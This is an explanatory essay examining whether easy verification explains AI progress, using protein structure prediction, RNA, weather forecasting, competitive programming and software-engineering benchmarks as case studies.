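Early methods for predicting which positions in a protein are in contact examined each pair separately. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together without touching, and these methods could not distinguish such pairs from real contacts. From around 2010, researchers developed statistical methods that considered all the pairs at once. The accuracy of contact prediction reached nearly 50% in 2016 and, with neural networks, about 70% in 2018. Much of the useful information had been in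 the data before anyone knew how to extract it.

The jump from 2018 to 2020 also came mainly from better methods. AlphaFold 2 trained only on laboratory structures released by 30 April 2018, so teams in that year's contest could have downloaded the same ones. It did have newer sequence collections, but removing two of its databases lowered its score by only 6.1 points, compared with the gain of about 25 points on the hardest proteins. The new network could give more weight to some related sequences than to others. It also produced atom positions directly, so training could improve the final structure instead of an intermediate map of distances.

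Better simulators do not explain the breakthrough. Simulating the forces between atoms is too slow and inaccurate even for medium-sized proteins. In 2008, CASP added a category for improving rough models because its organisers expected high accuracy to require physics. In 2020, only four methods in this category improved their starting models on average, and none of the refined models came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the scoring formulas in these programs can already rank the best structure highest, but the programs get stuck in other shapes before they reach it. Like the players in Generals.io, the programs had a usable score but could rarely find a high-scoring answer.

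Researcher attention is harder to assess. DeepMind's team was larger than a typical academic group and knew more about deep learning. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues believe the other participants together had far more people and computing power, divided among many competing groups. If so, concentrating effort in one team mattered more than the total amount of effort.

The contest did help to attract that effort and spread the results. DeepMind's 2018 entry built directly on ideas from earlier participants. DeepMind released no code for that entry and published the full details only months later, yet by 2020 other groups had clearly surpassed it. DeepMind and the other groups could see which ideas were worth copying because the contest's scores were public and trusted.

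### After AlphaFold 2

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and the next CASP contest, in 2022, was much more even. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no stand-out group on single proteins, and most of the leading groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Gains that year were larger on complexes, in which several proteins bind together.

By 2024, there was little room to improve predictions for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the contestants did not miss the overall fold of any target. Protein complexes were harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of those targets were very difficult, and that each group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. Most groups relied on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successors to AlphaFold 2 for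 predicting complexes. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau.

Many of the difficult targets were antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. An antibody develops inside one animal, often within weeks, while most other protein partners have evolved together over millions of years. Related sequences therefore contain few clues about where an antibody will attach. CASP checks these predictions against laboratory structures, as it does the others, so the poor results are more likely due to the missing evolutionary data than to any difference in verification.

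The 2026 contest, CASP17, gave immune complexes their own category, and its results came out at the end of November. Xinhua journalists Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the most promising structure. Rankings don't show how accurate the predictions were, so we can't tell from them whether the plateau has ended.

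Predicting a protein's structure has become much easier than checking the prediction. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes an open atlas of structures predicted by a newer tool, ESMFold2. Laboratories can test only a small fraction of such predictions.

General-purpose AI agents can now attempt protein structure prediction too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested programming agents and found that they predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but their accuracy dropped sharply without it. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so these answers are hard to check even for strong general models.

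### Why RNA lags behind

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes. Much as with proteins, a program receives a sequence, and assessors compare its prediction with an unpublished laboratory structure. A separate contest called RNA-Puzzles has run blind tests for over a decade, and RNA joined CASP as a pilot category in 2022. Checking predictions is no harder for RNA than for proteins. CASP planned shorter deadlines for RNA and DNA in 2026 because laboratories can determine some of these structures quickly.

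Predictions are much worse for RNA and DNA than for proteins. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) uses the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.45 treated as roughly the right fold. In 2024, contestants reached that level on 21 of 36 RNA and DNA targets, and 19 of those 21 resembled a structure that was already known. No prediction for a previously unseen natural RNA scored above 0.8.

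Kretsch and colleagues tested whether RNA's flexibility makes high scores impossible by comparing RNA structures that different laboratories had determined independently. When the measurements were reasonably sharp, the two versions agreed with scores of 0.8 to 1.0, so the predictions had plenty of room to improve.

The most obvious difference is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. The number of related sequences also seems to matter. Four of the 2024 targets came from ROOL, an RNA family that had no known structure. The best prediction scored 0.376 for the member with 551 sequences in its automatic alignment and 0.284 for the member with 43, though both predictions were poor. For another RNA, OLE, contestants got the overall fold right with no similar structure to copy, probably because OLE had many known relatives.

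More attention to RNA has not closed the gap so far. The 2024 contest attracted 65 RNA groups, more than the one before, and many tried deep learning. Kretsch and colleagues found that the best predictions improved on the most similar known structure by an average of 0.060, compared with 0.027 in earlier contests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Human experts led the rankings, and 12 groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server on single molecules. According to CASP, a later competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, confirmed that deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA.

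Data may not be the whole explanation. RNA has an alphabet of only four letters, while proteins have 20 amino acids, so each position in an RNA sequence gives less information about its surroundings. Kretsch and colleagues expect RNA to need new methods, not just those that worked for proteins. Still, protein and RNA predictions have had similar blind checks and very different results, which is hard to explain if verification determines how fast AI advances.

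### Moving proteins and binding strength

Many proteins switch between shapes as they work. One target in 2020 was a transporter that moves substances across a cell membrane by opening first to one side and then to the other. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were almost identical and captured only one of these states. To predict the other, DeepMind's researchers had to give the network known structures of related proteins in that state and cut the number of related sequences from 5,702 to 30. With the full set of sequences, the supplied structures had little effect on the predictions.

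Predictions of flexible proteins are also hard to check. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point to a shortage of experimental data for judging them. For some of these proteins, CASP has no detailed structure of each state and has to compare predictions with less detailed measurements. Slow progress on flexible proteins therefore fits both explanations, since data and good checks are both scarce.

Drug designers also need to know how strongly two molecules bind. A structure shows where a drug sits on a protein but does not directly show how strongly it binds, which has to be measured separately. Adaptyv's 2026 *Protein Design Competition* offered over $1 million of laboratory testing for more than 5,000 new protein designs, which suggests that each test costs roughly $200. That is cheap compared with months of work on a structure, but at that rate, checking a million attempts, a modest number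 for RL, would cost about $200 million.

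## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasts are among the most thoroughly checked predictions in the world. A forecast for Thursday gives temperatures, winds and rainfall for particular places, and by Friday weather stations and satellites have measured the actual conditions. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes this as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. Forecasters measure their errors worldwide every day, so they can tell whether a change to a model has helped. Researchers can also compare forecasts from different weather centres in a shared archive. The archive has existed for 20 years, according to *TIGGE at 20* (2026) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts are the usual standard of comparison.

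### How to score a forecast

The most common score for a single forecast is the root mean square error. A computer squares the error at each place, averages the squares and takes the square root. If a forecast is 1 °C too warm in one town and 3 °C too cold in another, the score is √((1 + 9) / 2), or about 2.2 °C.

Squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately, which favors cautious forecasts. Suppose a town will be either 18 °C or 22 °C tomorrow, with equal odds, depending on when a cold front arrives. A forecast of 20 °C has a squared error of 4 either way. A forecast of 22 °C has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8. The best forecast by this score is 20 °C, even though that temperature will not occur.

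Weather centres therefore also run ensembles, which are dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 forecasts out of 50 show rain, the chance of rain is about 30%. The standard score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the temperature that occurred, and X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term is the average error. The second lowers the score as the forecasts spread out, so an ensemble scores best when its spread matches the real uncertainty. In the example, an ensemble split evenly between 18 °C and 22 °C scores 1 whatever happens. If every forecast in the ensemble is 20 °C, it scores 2, and if every forecast is 22 °C, it scores 2 on average.

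Both scores need a true value at every point on the map, but most of the ocean has no weather stations. Forecasters usually compare their predictions with an analysis, which is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere based on observations and a short forecast. Weather centres need an analysis anyway to start the next forecast, so scoring the previous one takes almost no extra work.

### A day per decade

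In traditional forecasting, a supercomputer starts with the analysis and solves physics equations for the movement, heat and moisture of the air. By 2015 it did this at about half a billion points for each time step. Bauer and colleagues found that these forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. When ECMWF began work in the 1970s, skill at ten days was "little more than a dream", according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*. Forecasters reached that level in February 2010.

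Physics models improved this slowly, even though forecasts are easy to check, because people had to work out how to fix the errors. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast* that having more historical data does not make a physics model more accurate. Experts have to devise better equations and approximations, which is slow and expensive.

### Learning from ERA5

Machine learning can use historical data directly, but old observations are patchy. ECMWF fills the gaps with a reanalysis called ERA5. It takes 12 hours of past observations at a time, combines them with a short forecast from a physics model, and finds the state of the atmosphere that best fits both. Where nobody measured the weather, the forecast supplies the estimate. The result is an hourly record of the global atmosphere over many decades, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator.

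Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a neural network, on 39 years of ERA5 data. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the current weather and repeats the process, so 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Each weather state has 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, at each of about a million grid points, for a total of 235 million values.

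In training, the program compared each predicted state with the ERA5 state for the same time and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error. It scored only one step at first, then gradually increased to 12 steps, or three days, so the network also learned to handle errors in its own earlier predictions.

GraphCast gives only one forecast, and its training on squared error makes that forecast blurry when the future is uncertain. DeepMind's next model, GenCast, produces an ensemble of forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GenCast*, 2023) trained it to refine random noise into a plausible weather state at each step, so different noise leads to different forecasts.

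| | GraphCast | GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Single, 10 days | Ensemble, 15 days |
| ECMWF physics model used for comparison | High-resolution forecast (HRES) | Ensemble (ENS) |
| Test year | 2018 | 2019 |
| Score | Root mean square error | CRPS |
| Targets on which the AI did better | 90.3% of 1,380 | 97.4% of 1,320 |
| Time for one forecast on one AI chip | Under 1 minute | About 8 minutes |

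A target is one quantity at one height, forecast a set time ahead. GraphCast did worse mostly in the stratosphere, high above the weather that people experience. With the two highest levels excluded, it was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. Its blurry forecasts had an advantage on squared error, so Lam and colleagues also compared the two models after blurring each one's forecasts by the amount that gave it the best score. GraphCast was still better on 88.0% of targets.

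### Why the breakthrough came in 2022

Forecasts had been easy to score for decades before AI overtook the physics models in 2022 and 2023, so ease of scoring cannot explain the timing.

New data is a more promising explanation, but researchers could have tried something similar much earlier with older data. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) dates the launch of ERA5 to 2016, and ECMWF released the years back to 1979 in stages, by about 2019. ECMWF's previous reanalysis also went back to 1979, and its grid points were about 80 kilometres apart. In early 2022 the researcher Ryan Keisler published a network that used a coarser grid, with points about 110 kilometres apart, and Lam and colleagues list it among the first to approach the accuracy of ECMWF's physics model. Data at that resolution had been available for about a decade, though ERA5 was more accurate, which probably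 helped.

A few more years of training data made only a modest difference. Lam and colleagues trained versions of GraphCast on data through 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, then tested them all on 2021. The most recent data improved the forecasts, but the version trained on data through 2017 was still competitive with HRES.

Hardware and methods had both improved. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, far fewer than the 5,000 that AlphaZero used. But each weather state contained 235 million values, and GraphCast was the largest version its developers could practically fit in memory. A model this detailed would have been very hard to train on the chips of a decade earlier. Its design was also recent. Some of its developers had used similar networks to simulate fluids in 2020 and 2021.

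The best argument that easier checking helped AI weather forecasting advance comes from WeatherBench, a benchmark that Stephan Rasp and colleagues published in 2020. It provided ERA5 data in a convenient form, with standard scores, so machine-learning researchers could compare models without first becoming experts in meteorology. Lam and colleagues credit benchmarks like it with helping the field advance. WeatherBench made checking easier for these newcomers, but it also gave them training data, and weather centres had long used similar scores.

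The technology companies Nvidia, Huawei and Google also published global models in 2022. They had engineers and chips, and they didn't need their own satellites or weather stations because ERA5 was free. Their resources were clearly useful, though Keisler alone developed the network that came close to matching conventional forecasts at the start of that year. Better data, chips, methods and funding arrived within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from the timing how much each one contributed.

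### Is training error a cheap check?

A defender of verifier's law could reply that GraphCast learned by having its answers checked, since the training program compared its predictions with ERA5, and each comparison took very little computation. Weather also has all five of Wei's properties, at least in ordinary conditions, so the law correctly predicts that AI should be good at forecasting it.

GraphCast, like AlphaFold 2, learned from correct answers and not just from a score. If its forecast is 2 °C too warm over Paris and 1 °C too cold over Madrid, the training program can correct both errors separately.

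As with the Protein Data Bank, the same records are used both to train models and to check their answers. For rainfall, the two are partly separate, because ERA5's figures have known biases but satellites and rain gauges provide other ways to check a forecast. *WeatherNext 3*, a paper on DeepMind's newest weather model, describes training on satellite estimates of rainfall. The model's rain forecasts were much better than those of earlier global models when compared with several sets of measurements. Those measurements could have shown that earlier forecasts were poor, but training on better rainfall data seems to have helped improve them. The model also changed in other ways, which may explain some of the improvement.

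### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF began running its own AI model, AIFS, as an official forecast in February 2025 and added an AI ensemble that July. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with several AI models, including one based on GraphCast. The company Brightband now scores AI and physics models every day on a public leaderboard, *Operational WeatherBench*.

WeatherNext 3 makes hourly forecasts, with surface conditions on a 0.1-degree grid (about 11 kilometres). Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced in September that the model was in Search, Gemini and Maps. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by September, DeepMind's models had predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic and Pacific storms more accurately than the official forecasts of the US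 National Hurricane Center.

Most of these systems still depend on physics models. ECMWF used one to make ERA5, and an AI forecast usually starts from a physics-based analysis of the current weather. So a simulator contributed to AI's success, although GraphCast never trained inside one. This dependence may be weakening. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system, now running in real time, that forecasts directly from observations.

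### Record-breaking weather

A model that learns from past weather may struggle with weather that has never happened before. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on heat, cold and wind that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, counting each grid point and time separately. GraphCast beat HRES on temperature overall at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), but HRES was more accurate on the records. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew the further the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

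Some of this comes from how the forecasts were scored. The models in this test gave single forecasts, and a model trained on squared error predicts 20 °C when 18 °C and 22 °C are equally likely. If researchers examine only the days that reached 22 °C, the forecasts look too cold, even though they were the best possible by the score used in training. Examining only the records that occurred also ignores false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that HRES tended to win when only those records were scored, while AI models generally won on scores that included false alarms. HRES missed fewer records than the AI models but predicted more that never occurred.

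Comparing ensembles avoids much of this problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google's AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble for 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat scored 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the AI ensembles.

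Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that the AI advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind as they raised the threshold further above the old record. The claim that AI cannot predict unprecedented heat therefore seems wrong, at least for ensembles, but the evidence is weaker for other extremes. Several studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tracked tropical cyclones well but underestimated the intensity of the strongest ones.

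Extremes are also harder to check than ordinary weather, even with the same scoring formula. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better when checked against the operational analysis, while the results against ERA5 were mixed. The ensembles also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. A small error in the analysis can decide whether a hot day counts as a record, even though it hardly affects a global average.

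### Weeks ahead

Forecasts for two to six weeks ahead are much less accurate than those for the next few days. One reason is that the atmosphere is chaotic, so differences too small to measure today can lead to completely different weather later. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that most of the information in the starting conditions is gone after about two weeks, while the slower influence of the oceans and land is still weak. More data or a better verifier cannot recover information missing from the starting measurements.

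Examples are also scarce, because much of the forecasting skill at this range comes from large events, such as sudden warmings of the stratosphere, that occur only a few times a year. Forty years of hourly data cover about 350,000 hours but contain perhaps a hundred events of a given kind.

Physics models can help separate these causes because they don't have to learn each kind of event from examples. If a physics model predicts something well and an AI model does not, the AI model's training data may have had too few examples. If both do badly, the weather may be hard to predict. AIFS-SUBS, an experimental AI model that ECMWF announced in December 2026, matches the overall skill of the physics ensemble from week two to week six. This suggests that a shortage of examples is not the main reason its forecasts at that range are poor.

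Physics models have not reached the limit of predictability either. The AI model AIFS-SUBS made useful forecasts of one part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of storms that moves around the tropics, about eight days further ahead than the physics ensemble did.

The shortage of examples also makes it harder to tell which model is better, because one year of forecasts includes too few of the important events. ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of training to test the model on those years. Reserving more years would make the test more reliable but leave the model with even fewer examples to learn from.

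## Competitive programming and software engineering

AI may have progressed quickly in programming because programs can often be tested within seconds, or because there is an enormous public record of human work to learn from. Programming contests help separate these explanations because researchers have measured how much some stages of training add to a model's score.

### How hidden tests judge a program

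Competitors in a programming contest have a few hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) gives an example from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests. The program receives two strings of letters and has to decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing backspace in place of some letters. For "ababa" and "ba" the answer is yes, because pressing backspace instead of the first and fourth letters leaves "ba".

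Competitors see a few example inputs with the right answers. When they submit a program, the contest's server runs it on a larger set of hidden tests and compares its output with the correct output. For this problem, the program also has to finish within two seconds. A program that tried every combination of backspaces would work on short strings but take far too long on a string of 100,000 letters.

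The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, gives credit only for programs that pass every test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, divides each problem into subtasks with their own points, so a program that handles only the easier cases still earns some points.

Developers can use the same kind of tests to reward a model during training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the chip company Nvidia did this with 2,847 past problems. At each training step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, and only programs that earned full credit received a reward.

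Good tests take work to write, even though running them takes very little compute. Li and colleagues inspected programs that had passed every test in existing problem collections and found that 30% to 60% were wrong. They made new tests by altering old inputs, and kept a test only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. The new tests, along with dropping problems that had too few tests, cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4% in their own collection, although many programs that were too slow still passed. Data improved the verifier in this case, because the method needed human solutions to compare.

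### From the median to first place

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system, learned mostly by imitation. It trained on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on people's solutions to about 13,000 contest problems. It could write up to a million programs for each new problem. It discarded those that failed the example tests, usually more than 99% of them, then grouped the rest by their outputs on extra inputs and submitted at most ten. In ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, it finished slightly below the median competitor on average. Li and colleagues estimated its Codeforces rating at 1238.

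OpenAI used RL to train its reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a Codeforces rating of 808 for GPT-4o, which did not have this training. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 1258, its successor o1 reached 1673, and an early version of o3 reached 2724, higher than 99.8% of competitors.

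OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 IOI, where it scored 213 of 600 points and placed in the 49th percentile. A year later, its system would have ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*, the strongest model in that system had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used it for programming without modification, so much of the skill evidently carried over from more general training.

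According to the results site CPHOF, the winning team at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini model took less than half an hour to solve a problem that no university team solved.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring the world's best competitive programmers to Japan. In the 2026 algorithm contest, an OpenAI system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. One of the hardest problems took the system about three hours and several failed attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the set six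 months earlier.

Xu Qiwen of China won the 2026 IOI with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Nvidia's system scored 535.4 in an unofficial run on the same problems, held during the contest and before the problems were public. The system kept to the contestants' time and submission limits but used up to 760 GPUs.

### What each stage of training added

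Training on public code helped AlphaCode. Li and colleagues trained a smaller version of the model with and without it. Each version wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The version trained only on contest problems and solutions solved 4.5% of new problems, while the one also trained on public code solved 12.4%. Models trained only on public code could solve very few contest problems.

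Codeforces keeps wrong submissions as well as right ones, along with the verdict on each. Li and colleagues used these verdicts to label each solution as correct or incorrect during training, so they could then ask the model for a correct one. In the same test, this and a related change raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6%.

GPT-4o had learned from a great deal of public code, yet its rating was only 808. The jump to 2724 within a year or so suggests that RL added something that imitation of human code had not. OpenAI credits RL for most of the gain, but its comparisons do not isolate the effect of RL, because the models may have differed in other ways and o3's training used much more computing power than o1's.

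Ficek and colleagues separate the stages more clearly. They first trained a small general-purpose model to imitate the reasoning and solutions of a stronger AI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then applied reinforcement learning. Finally, they let the model submit programs in five rounds and use the scores from each round to improve its next attempts.

| Stage | IOI 2025 score (out of 600) | ICPC 2025 problems solved |
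|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 130 | 17% |
| After imitation | 280 | 47% |
| After RL | 291 | 51% |
| With five rounds of feedback | 468 | 78% |

Imitation added 150 points to the model's IOI score, while RL added only 11. RL without the imitation stage added about 19, raising the score from 130 to about 149. This appears to count against verifier's law, because the tests were accurate and easy to run, yet the model learned far more from examples.

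But the imitation stage was much larger. The model went through 1.2 million worked solutions three times, while the chosen RL version had made only about 40,000 attempts, each graded pass or fail. The stronger AI had also almost certainly acquired some of its skill through RL on problems with automatic checks. If so, the small model was copying abilities that RL had helped to produce. The experiment shows that imitation is an efficient way to acquire a skill that another model already has, but it doesn't show how that other model acquired it.

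The same doubt applies to Nvidia's IOI 2026 system. In the last stage of training, the team trained it to imitate another AI, because RL on such a large model exceeded their computing budget. But they started from a model that had already been trained with RL on verifiable rewards.

Programming fits the law better than protein structure prediction or weather forecasting does. Models in all three fields improved by learning from a huge number of right answers, but the programming results from GPT-4o to o3 suggest that practice on problems with checkable answers took models much further. Imitation also becomes less useful once a model is better than everyone it could copy.

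### Using checks while working

Tests can also improve a model's answers without changing the model. OpenAI's 2024 IOI system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask but could submit only 50 per problem. It chose which to submit by running the programs on tests it had generated and using a learned estimate of each program's quality. This scored 213 points, compared with about 156 for choosing at random. If the system could have submitted 10,000 programs per problem and had each one checked by the hidden tests, it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

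The later model o3 often checked its own work without a human-designed procedure. For some problems, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both programs on small inputs and compared their outputs. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 396 on the same IOI.

In the Nvidia experiment, the five rounds of feedback added 177 points, 16 times as many as RL did. Some of that gain came from making more attempts, since the model wrote up to 200 programs in each round and submitted ten. Still, its score rose from 361 after the first round to 468 after the fifth. Progress levelled off sooner on ICPC problems, and Ficek and colleagues suspect this is because a pass/fail verdict gives the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores. Wei's fifth property, a continuous reward, seems to matter at this stage too.

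*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another small model that benefited greatly from repeated attempts. In the Nvidia team's tests, the model scored about 223 points on the 2025 IOI with one attempt at each problem. With up to 2,000 attempts per subtask over as many as 50 rounds, it scored 439, just above the gold threshold.

A model's own uncertainty can help choose among its attempts without an outside check. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) agree that extra computing at this stage has worked best in mathematics and programming because answers there are easy to check. They also tried picking the attempt in which the model was least uncertain near the end of its answer. This worked about as well as taking a majority vote among the answers, and it improved the choice of engineering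 designs, which are harder to check.

### Very long tasks that are cheap to check

Most contest problems take a good programmer minutes or hours. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looks at much larger software engineering (SWE) projects. He measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an AI can complete it half the time. He compares these projects with a set of mostly technical tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities.

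On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimates the time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. As of March, he put the horizon on these tasks somewhere between a month and several years, assuming the AI could spend about as much as a human would cost. He based these estimates on a handful of demonstrations and his own trials, not on a benchmark.

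In two of those trials, he set AI agents to work on projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and later reminded the agents of their priorities, told them to keep going and had them clean up the code. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

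Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 the horizon would be years to decades if the AI had to succeed 50% of the time, but only hours or days if it had to succeed 90% of the time. The gap is so wide mainly because tasks that take people equally long vary in difficulty for AI. An AI might finish one year-long project, fail completely at another, and also fail at some tasks that take a person an afternoon.

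Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on the task and measure whether it is improving, and the model can check its own work as it goes. He suspects the second matters more. Developers can check some tasks during training that the AI can't easily check on the job, perhaps because only the developers have the answer key. He thinks AI does worse on these tasks than on ones both can easily check, and that this drop is larger than the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

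Checking its work as it goes could let an AI complete much longer tasks, even if it gets no better at any single attempt. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a test catches every mistake and the AI gets one retry with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of getting all 100 right rises to about 78%.

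If Greenblatt is right, a law about *training* would leave much of AI's advantage on checkable software unexplained, including AlphaEvolve's success. The broader claim that AI does best where answers are easy to check would still hold, but for a different reason.

### Easy to check or easy to divide?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post offered another explanation, that these projects are easy to split up. A programmer rebuilding an existing program, with the original and a full set of tests available, can pick one failing test, see what the original does, write that part and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. A large team could finish the job this way even if each person worked on it for only a few days and knew little about the rest. The AI would then need a horizon of days or a week, although the whole project would take one person months or years.

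The commenter expected such a team to make many mistakes in anything the tests did not cover and to write code that is hard to maintain. AI seems to fail in much the same way. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that an AI able to do a week's work at a time could still have a large effect if people can divide important projects into week-sized pieces.

The two explanations overlap because tests help make the work divisible. Without them, someone who changes one piece cannot easily tell whether it still works with the others. Tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide are therefore the most informative. Contest problems are good examples, since solving one often depends on a single idea that many helpers could not piece together. AI now beats the best people at these problems, so easy checking seems to help even when dividing the work does not. But contest problems are short, so results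 on them cannot explain success on projects that take months.

Greenblatt also gave AI a longer task of this kind, improving AI research code that people had already heavily optimised. The result was easy to check, but the AI made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. This was one task, but it suggests that easy checking lets AI complete very long tasks only when the work can also be done in small steps.

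The factor of 20 is therefore hard to attribute to checking alone. Greenblatt attributes most of the difference to the kinds of task in each group, including how easily an AI can improve its work step by step. The factor also compares how capable AI is on each group of tasks, not how fast it is improving. Greenblatt reports that horizons on METR's tasks doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, AI would make up a 20-fold difference in about 15 months.

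### Passing the tests and getting merged

Programmers also want code that is readable, fits the rest of the project and does not cause trouble later, but tests cover little of this. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software, shows how much difference it makes that tests miss these qualities. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a project's code from before a fix and a description of the problem, then writes a change to the code. One set of tests checks that the change solves the problem, and another checks that everything else still works.

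For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they did not know who or what had written each change.

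The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR adjusted the scores for their strictness. A model scored 50% if they accepted 34% of its changes. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

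Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, so the tests may reject another that works. This was rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at AI changes that had failed the tests, they found valid changes for only one of 27 problems.

METR's comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one way, because a human programmer would normally revise the change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are now old, so the exact share of acceptable changes is probably out of date.

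The difference between maintainers' scores and test scores is less certain in how fast they rose than in their level. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

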